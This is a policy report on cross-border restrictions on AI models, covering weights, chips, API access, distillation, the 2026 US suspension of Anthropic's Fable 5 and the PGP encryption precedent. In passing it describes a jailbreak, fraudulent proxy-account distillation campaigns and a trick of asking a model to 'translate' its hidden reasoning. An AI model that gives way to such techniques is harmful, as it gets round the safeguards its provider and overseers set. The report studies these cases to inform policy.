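# Restricting AI Capability Across Borders: What Partial Measures Can Do and What a National Block Cannot

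## What can cross a border, and two standards for containing it

Cross-border restrictions on artificial intelligence are rules and technical measures meant to keep people in another country, or of another nationality, from using an AI model's capabilities. Governments impose some through export law, and companies impose others voluntarily by refusing customers in certain places. The models at issue are mostly large language models, which take in text and write text back, and can also produce software, analyse data or operate a computer.

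Such a restriction is meant to hold back capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Customs officers cannot inspect a capability such as finding flaws in software. It crosses borders through files, logins, pages of text, chips and people, each of which gives the recipient a different share of the capability.

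### How people reach a model

A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer. For example, a model performs inference when it uses what it has learned to produce an itinerary for somebody who asks for a travel plan.

The text goes in and out as tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens are about 75 English words, so a 1,500-word letter is about 2,000 tokens. Providers commonly charge by the token, so tokens are also a convenient measure of how much has passed from a model to a customer. But OpenAI also bills as output the intermediate working that its reasoning models write, which does not appear in the answer.

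Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, meaning that its weights stay with the developer and everyone else uses it through a service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one whose user puts text in and gets text out but cannot see the procedure in between, which may involve one model or several. Business customers usually connect through an API, which lets their own software send queries and receive answers. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, may pass each question to another company's model and show the shopper the reply, without the shopper knowing which model answered or the model's provider knowing who the shopper is.

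Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. Someone who has the weights can compute the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which is much more information than the finished text a closed service returns. Moonshot AI also offers the model through an API, according to *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, so many users may never download the weights. Some closed models allow an intermediate kind of access, in which customers train the model further on their own examples while the developer keeps the weights.

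### Six things that can cross

Weights can be moved across a border as ordinary files. The cloud company Hyperstack measured its copy of Kimi K3 at 1,560.94 gigabytes in 96 files, which would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run it without an account or permission. A developer cannot recall published weights, because removing them from a hosting site leaves the copies people have already stored elsewhere. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in much the same position as someone who downloaded published ones, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025.

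The file is useless without computing power. One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on sixteen of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips in two machines. Computing power can cross a border as chips, either directly or through a third country. It can also cross as a cloud rental, where the customer sends files to chips that stay abroad. A buyer who cannot get the best chips may combine a larger number of weaker ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls on chips do not by themselves provide a way to detect diversion through third countries, or to stop buyers from substituting cloud services or pooled weaker chips.

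Using a model therefore takes both weights and chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that, under most plausible regimes, anyone automating research forbidden by an international agreement would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, listed weights and chips as separate controlled items in a January 2025 rule that the government has since withdrawn.

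Access to a running model gives a foreign user the use of the provider's weights and chips, and requires only a login and a means of payment. If the provider closes the account, the user keeps only the answers already received. Access can also be resold. Proxy resellers pass on queries from people the provider does not serve, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

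Written answers are the easiest thing to move across a border because they are text. A program the model wrote keeps working after the user's account is gone, and its owner can send it anywhere. But someone who has only the output can't use the model for new work, such as fixing the program's next bug.

A large collection of one model's answers can be used to train another model to acquire some of the first one's skill (distillation). Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average of some 670 exchanges per account would not be unusual for a business customer. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have refined highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one, although this requires a decent model to start from. There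 is no obvious number of exchanges between 1,000 and 16 million that separates heavy use from copying.

The remaining item is know-how, meaning the techniques and design choices that make models better or cheaper to train. It sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, note that some of it can pass in a short conversation or a glance at a screen. They also point out that a stolen weight file gives the thief one model, ready to use, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief also has chips, data and engineers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that if the leading groups neither publish nor leak their methods, outsiders will be limited to what they can learn from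 the open-source community, perhaps several months behind the frontier.

### Two standards and five measures

Perfect containment means that no excluded person gains the capability by any of these routes. The standard depends on who counts as excluded. People living abroad, foreign citizens and foreign-owned companies are overlapping but different groups. For example, a foreign engineer employed in the exporting country is a foreign citizen but may not live abroad. Under any definition, a single leak means containment has failed, and if model weights leak, the failure is permanent.

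Practical containment means that excluded people get the capability later, at higher cost, in a weaker form, or in a way that somebody can trace. This standard can be met to different degrees, so applying it requires measurement. This report uses five measures.

*Delay* is the time between the date the excluded group would have gained the capability without the restriction and the date it actually gains it. The first date is always an estimate. Substitutes limit the delay. If a freely downloadable model will offer the same skill in six months, blocking a closed one for two years delays access to that skill by only six months. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent tests.

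*Added cost* is the extra money, labour and computing power that the recipient must spend. It means little unless compared with the recipient's alternatives. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a laboratory that would otherwise have to do so will not be deterred by an extra few thousand.

*Share of the flow stopped* is the fraction of attempted transfer that the restriction blocks, measured in a stated unit such as accounts, queries or tokens. A high share can mislead, because blocking nine-tenths of 16 million exchanges would still let 1.6 million through, 1,600 times the smallest collection mentioned above.

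*Traceability* is how often an investigator can link a leaked answer, file or model to its origin. A traceability rate means little without the false positive rate, which is how often the same test wrongly flags a user, text or model. Tracing gives a provider or a court somebody to act against, but it does not block anything by itself.

*Cost to legitimate users* is the money, time, privacy and service that people lose because of a restriction not aimed at them. It can be large. When a US order in June 2026 required licences for foreign nationals to use two Anthropic models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes businesses whose work stopped mid-task.

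In an invented case, a company sells access to a closed model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A foreign laboratory, which the company refuses to serve, wants a million of the model's answers as training data. With no measures in place, the laboratory would pay 5 cents an answer, collect them all in one month and train its own model in two more. Instead, the company checks customers' identities and closes accounts that show unusual activity. The laboratory therefore uses a proxy reseller, which charges 20 cents for each answer delivered. It sends a million requests over six months and receives 400,000 answers. Training still takes two months.

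| Measure | Without the checks | With the checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Model ready in month 3 | Model ready in month 8 | 5 months |
| Added cost | $50,000 for answers | $80,000 for answers | $30,000 |
| Share of the flow stopped | None | 600,000 of 1,000,000 requests | 60% |
| Traceability | No evidence sought | 100,000 of 400,000 delivered answers linked to the laboratory | 25% |
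| Cost to legitimate users | None | All 20,000 customers show identity papers; 300 lose service for a week by mistake | 1.5% wrongly locked out |

Suppose also that the laboratory's model finds 34 of 50 flaws planted in a test program, while a model trained on the full million answers would have found 40. The checks blocked 60% of the answers and reduced the number of flaws found by 15%. They failed by the perfect standard, but their value by the practical standard depends on what the company wanted them to achieve.

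### Three aims

People who argue for restrictions often want several things at once. Anthropic, which has a commercial stake, warns in a single post about copied models that lack safeguards against bioweapons, about America losing its lead, and about particular laboratories using a service closed to them. Each worry requires different measures.

One aim of a restriction is to withhold a dangerous skill. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, in April 2026 Anthropic judged its most powerful model too dangerous for public release and limited testing to the US government and a few dozen trusted cybersecurity vendors and technology companies. Nationality is a rough guide to who is dangerous, since a criminal at home can do as much damage as one abroad. The share of the flow that is stopped matters less than usual, because one capable recipient may be enough to cause the harm. Delay matters a great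 deal if defenders use it to make repairs. In the invented case, five months would be valuable only if the software maker used them to fix all 50 flaws. Developers can also restrict the skill itself, by making the model refuse certain requests or by leaving the relevant material out of its training. This choice matters for open-weight models, since users can remove refusals. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against deliberate retraining as defences added later.

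Protecting a commercial or national lead is a different goal. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited it in its 2025 rule, quoting a statute under which national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology. Ordinary use abroad, such as a student having an essay translated, does little to shorten that lead. A rival needs bulk training data, know-how, weights and chips, so the measures to watch are how long controls delay the rival and how much they add to its costs. Even a well-guarded lead shrinks with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. In the invented case, an eight-month wait leaves the laboratory copying an outdated model if the company replaces its model every six months, but if the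 company replaces it every two years, the laboratory has caught up with most of the current one.

A provider may also want to deny service to a named organisation. Anthropic, for example, offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Checking location alone would not enforce this rule, because a subsidiary in a third country would pass. The provider needs to know who the customer is, who owns it and on whose behalf it is asking. Such a denial can succeed completely even if the organisation gets an equally good model from another supplier the next day, because the aim concerns the provider's own conduct. The most important measures here are traceability and the share of the organisation's requests that the provider refuses. The invented company did badly by these measures, since it answered the laboratory 400,000 times and could show whom it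 was serving in only a quarter of those cases.

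## The national block: what it requires, and what happened in June 2026

A national block bars everyone outside a country, or every foreign national, from using a model. A government that orders one aims for perfect containment and must meet five requirements at the same time.

The law must define whom it excludes, for instance whether that means an American working in Paris or a French engineer working in Seattle. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, US export law defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. The French engineer would therefore be a foreign person if she were on a temporary work visa, but not if she were a permanent resident.

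The provider must then identify these people. An email address, a payment card and a rough location do not establish anyone's nationality, and many users have no account with the provider. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, warns that compliance may extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes requests to a controlled model. In that case, a shop whose chatbot runs on such a model would need to know its customers' nationalities.

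A national block requires every copy of the weights to stay under control. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials enforce them by tracking inventories and serial numbers. This argument is stronger for text than for the weights of a large closed model, which sit on servers that a company can guard.

A national block also requires that no equally good model be available abroad. Otherwise, excluded users switch suppliers and lose very little. A government has less control over this than over any other requirement on the list, because foreign laboratories mostly answer to other governments.

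A national block also requires that permitted users not pass answers to people abroad. An American can paste a model's reply into an email to someone in Toronto in a few seconds, and neither the provider nor the government will know.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards that block many requests about hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

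Officials were already uneasy about who had access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to use an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials thought might be linked to China. According to a person close to Anthropic, the company had promptly ended one telecommunications firm's access when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

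The immediate cause of the order was a jailbreak discovered by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on 11 June. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he did so on a call arranged to discuss another subject. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering an official request for feedback.

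The next day, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He replied that the bypass was specific and much less serious than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

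News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The first half of that phrase covered the American in Paris. The second covered the visa holder in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

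The order was formally a licence requirement rather than a ban, but a company with a mass-market product could not in practice apply for a licence for each user. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The shutdown avoided the recognition problem, because a provider that serves nobody does not need to identify anyone. It also stopped foreigners from getting new answers second-hand. But the public had been using Fable 5 for three days, and people kept whatever code and text they had collected.

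Americans lost the models along with everyone else. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes legal software, told a court that it had instantly lost the newest tool at the centre of its development work. The complaint abroad was about dependence. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, who said that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off.

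### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter cited legal provisions but did not explain the danger. Officials and their allies gave the government's reasons afterwards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and the company's. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had proof. Another senior official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

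In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He said assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026).

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless argues that if officials concluded a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and settle the technical merits later. This is reasonable where a delay could do permanent harm, and a published attack method is hard to take back. The argument also depends on the model offering attackers something they could not already get.

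Anthropic denied that it did. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It added that no provider could currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling a product over a narrow one would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

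Anthropic then tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried that task on eight models, including Kimi K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

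Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted this result. They are still good evidence on the narrow question of whether a foreigner could have obtained the reported answers without Fable 5. They provide little evidence about Mythos 5 with its safeguards lifted, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The order would have withheld something valuable if Amazon's technique could have been extended to make Fable 5 behave like Mythos 5. Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had found such a universal jailbreak, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. On that evidence, the order mostly kept from foreigners something they could get elsewhere.

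Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a broader version of the point in an open letter. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. The last two claims are in slight tension, because if the alternatives were that close to the best models, defenders could use them too. But a few months' advantage may matter more to a defender, who has to find every serious flaw, than to an attacker, who needs only one.

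### Partial approval, then withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of approved US companies and federal agencies at more than 100. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

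The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. For four days, therefore, selected users could use the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use the version it had made safe enough for the public. The arrangement makes sense as a solution to the recognition problem. Anthropic could check whether a customer was on a list of about a hundred organisations, and the government now relied on those organisations to vouch for their staff instead of requiring Anthropic to sort them by passport. At the same time, OpenAI was limiting the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, also at the government's request.

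Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms in Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

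The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

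Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments build on an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release.

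The company began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could come across it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion, because eight other models could do the same thing. If officials and the company had shared such a scale on 12 June, they would at least have been arguing about the same measure of severity.

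None of these measures depends on a user's nationality. Developers in Toronto and Texas regained access to the same slightly more restrictive model. The only visible preparation for a future order based on nationality was a change to Anthropic's privacy policy. HSF Kramer notes that the company amended it to allow collection of data on citizenship and nationality.

By the measures in the previous section, the block delayed both foreign and American users of Fable 5 by about two and a half weeks. The government did obtain a tighter safeguard and a set of promises. It is hard to know whether it needed to shut off the model to get them, because the government and Anthropic disagree about what the company offered beforehand.

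### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security telling a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that precede an ordinary rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China, usually naming specific customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreign person in the world.

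The method is attractive because it is fast and secret, and critics object to it for the same reasons. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that "is informed" letters did not require them to. That answer covers the procedure for such letters, but it leaves open whether the statute required more, because Lutnick had also relied on the provision about emerging technologies.

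Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first was the power, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the bureau require licences where goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for worry about those services, given the models' reported capabilities, but no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner regardless of country.

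The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, an engineer in Ohio who gives controlled designs to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa has exported them to Brazil.

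The rule plainly covers an Anthropic employee who works with the weights. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a customer who types a question and reads the reply, because the customer never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. The bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown also cites three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which businesses have relied on for the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled items, and this suggests that the bureau does not already have that power.

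The government's best reply may be distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If enough answers can transfer the first model's skills, then selling them slowly hands over the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. The comparison is persuasive as law, though copying a model's skills from its answers may prove easier than reconstructing source code. Even if it does, the argument supports limits on bulk collection but does not explain why a single question from a foreigner should need a licence.

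Rozenshtein suggests another route. US rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model's instructions for building such a tool might therefore count as technology themselves, and the user does receive them. This would justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify banning all answers, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the parties disputed. Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention any category of answer.

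Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

Anthropic did not go to court, but its customer Legion did. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion is based in the United States and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. It also invoked sanctions law's protection for informational materials, which is related to export law's exemption for published information.

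Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had no order in force to strike down. The government could argue that the case is now pointless, and Legion could answer that Lutnick has kept the option of reimposing the controls. As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling on whether the order was lawful. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models.

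### Controls on the weights

A government can avoid the argument about answers by controlling the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export law. The Biden administration included such a control in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, one of its last acts on the subject. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes the rule's unusual reach, which extended to weights that a company anywhere in the world had developed with US-origin chips. This was an attempt to deal with foreign substitutes, since so many of the world's developers train on American chips.

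But the rule exempted open-weight models, because officials judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat. The exemption was realistic for models that anyone could already download. It also meant that a foreign company could avoid the rule by publishing its model, after which anyone could download it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying that it stifled American innovation. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in a new rule about remote use of advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau states there that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so there is no record of how well it would have worked. Even if enforced, it would have made no difference to ordinary foreign users of Fable 5, because the weights stayed on servers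 and the users received only text. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could still write a more tailored control by adding the technical features of the models it is concerned about to a part of the export list reserved for new technologies.

China controls technology exports through a catalogue. In answers to press questions, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce explains that companies may not export technology listed as prohibited and need a licence to export technology listed as restricted (*商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问*, 2025). They may freely export unlisted technology but must register the contract.

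In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that regulators led by the ministry were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Announcement No. 48 followed in October and combined draft thresholds, open to comment, with a registration duty already in force.

Registration is binding, unlike a draft threshold, but if the new duty resembles the existing one for unlisted technology, a company that registers may go ahead with the export. The ministry gains a record of the transaction, which helps with tracing but does not stop the technology from spreading. Registration also suits a contract between two companies better than a public download, where the developer may not know who took the file. It also cannot retrieve the weights that Chinese companies have already published, such as those of Kimi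 K3.

| Requirement | US order of 12 June 2026 | US AI Diffusion Rule | China's Announcement No. 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of who is excluded | Met: everyone abroad and foreign persons at home | Met on paper, never applied | Partly met: concerns transfers abroad, with thresholds in draft |
| A way to recognise them | Not met: Anthropic shut out everyone | Partly met: a seller usually knows the buyer, but may not know whom the buyer is acting for | Partly met: registration can identify a contract partner, but not everyone who downloads a file |
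| Control of every copy of the weights | Met, as far as anyone knows: both models were closed | Not met: open-weight models exempt | Not met: published copies are already abroad |
| No foreign substitute | Not met for the reported capability: Kimi K2.7 matched it | Not met: reached some foreign models, but not open-weight ones | Not met: US developers offer strong models |
| No onward passing of answers | Not met: users kept earlier answers | Not met: covered weights only | Not met: a control on weights leaves answers free to travel |

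American and Chinese controls could affect each other. A hospital in Brazil that lost access to an American model would probably turn to a Chinese open-weight one. If the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing their best weights, the hospital would have fewer alternatives. An American block would then come closer to meeting the fourth requirement in Brazil, but not in China, where users would still have the Chinese models.

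## Copying, paraphrase and translation of text

None of the American or Chinese controls described above stopped a permitted user from passing an answer to someone abroad, and it is hard to see how any could. An answer is usually a few pages of text, which is free to copy and needs only a screen to read.

To stop text at a border, an inspector needs something to search for. Suppose a model examines a program and writes, "The login function copies the username into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length." A filter can easily catch exact copies of that sentence, but a customer might reword it for a friend as "If you type in more than 64 characters, they spill over into the memory next door." The two sentences share few words, but a programmer could repair the flaw, or an attacker exploit it, from either one or from a German translation. A filter that compared meanings might catch all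 three versions, but it might also catch an email from a human tester who had found the flaw on her own. Rewording can also weaken a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that helps identify its text.

Code and technical instructions lose much less in paraphrase than a poem does, because their value lies in the steps. A program still runs after somebody renames all its variables, and the recipient can check this by running it.

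Translation can also give the recipient more training data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They translated the answers with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The translation roughly doubled the collection without any new questions to o1.

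Translation requests can also extract text that a model's provider meant to withhold. Anthropic withholds most of Claude's reasoning traces, the working that the model writes before its final answer. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an organisation that obtained such traces by telling Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

### The size of weights and answers

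The Shanghai collection shows roughly how small a useful set of answers can be. If each of its 10,750 examples takes up 20 kilobytes, or about 3,300 English words, the whole set comes to 215 megabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory stick. OpenAI has not published o1's weights, so those of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, can be used in their place.

| Item | Calculation | Size | Compared with Kimi K3's weights |
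|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's weights | Measured | 1,560.94 GB | – |
| The Shanghai training set | 10,750 examples × 20 KB | 0.215 GB | About 7,260 times smaller |
| Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million × 20 KB | 3,020 GB | Nearly twice as large |

The small set was useful because the researchers already had a capable model to train. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), from the same university, reports that a model trained on tens of thousands of o1's worked solutions beat o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI release, on a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

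On the same assumption, Alibaba's alleged collection of answers would be larger than the weights of a leading model, so small size does not explain why answers are hard to contain. A developer never has to send its weights to anyone, but its business is sending out answers. Each answer is also useful by itself, so a thief can use part of a set, whereas half of a weight file is useless.

### The encryption precedent

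The United States has tried to restrict the spread of useful text before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. Such software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

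Officials treated printed code differently from code on a disk. The State Department ruled that anyone could export *Applied Cryptography*, a 1994 textbook by Bruce Schneier containing the source code for several strong encryption methods, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a defence article. *Electronic Speech*, an essay on Schneier's website, calls the disk ruling absurd. It quotes the reasoning of William Robinson, the official who wrote the ruling, that each listing on the disk had its own file and "the capability of being easily compiled into an executable subroutine". Robinson was right that the disk was more convenient, but a reader of the book only had to type the code in or scan it.

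The Commerce Department kept the distinction between print and electronic media when it took over the controls. Its rule of 30 December 1996, quoted in a *Prepared Statement* to Congress, controlled electronic source code but not printed source code. The department reserved the option of restricting printed code that people could scan.

In June 1997, the source code for a new version of PGP went on sale in the United States as a 12-volume, 6,000-page book. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that Stale Schumacher, who ran an international PGP website from Norway, bought a set with other activists and took it to Norway to scan back into electronic form. Schumacher called the operation "perfectly legal". *The History of Code is Free Speech*, a participant's recollection of sending a PGP book abroad, describes handing over a packed FedEx box at a meeting of privacy activists. The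 Commerce Department later questioned another of those involved. The controls delayed people determined to have PGP by some weeks and made them do a lot of tedious correction, since one wrongly scanned character can stop a program from working.

Meanwhile, two academics had gone to court. Daniel Bernstein, whose dispute with the government began when he was a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had written. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code was speech and that the State Department's controls on it violated the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in 1999, but then withdrew its opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on his website. He lost at first, but in April 2000 a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because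 programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court accepted that national security could still justify some regulation.

By then the government had changed the rules. From January 2000 companies could export mass-market encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, and people could post source code online if they notified the government. This left the courts with much less to decide, as Lutnick's withdrawal of the Fable 5 controls did in June 2026. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* notes that courts rarely review export controls, so a government that loosens or withdraws its controls before a court rules can leave the law unsettled for decades.

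The controls did have a large effect on ordinary users. For much of the 1990s, American companies could readily export only encryption software with short keys, typically 40 bits, so Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a weaker one abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one by trying values on about 120 workstations. Somebody who cared about secrecy could get PGP, but most people abroad used the browser they were given. By the measures in the first section, the controls stopped a large share of the flow but barely delayed the most determined recipients.

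Many websites still supported weak, export-grade encryption fifteen years after the US government gave up the policy behind it. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which tricked browsers into accepting this encryption. Breaking one of its keys by then took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a quarter of secure websites were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's own. Americans were therefore exposed to a weakness that their government had intended for foreigners.

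### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A model's answers can cross borders as PGP's code did, and more easily, because an English paragraph is still readable after a scanning error that would break a program. But anyone with the 6,000 pages of PGP's source code had the whole product and could build the program and run it on a home computer, while an answer from Claude is only one piece of the model's work.

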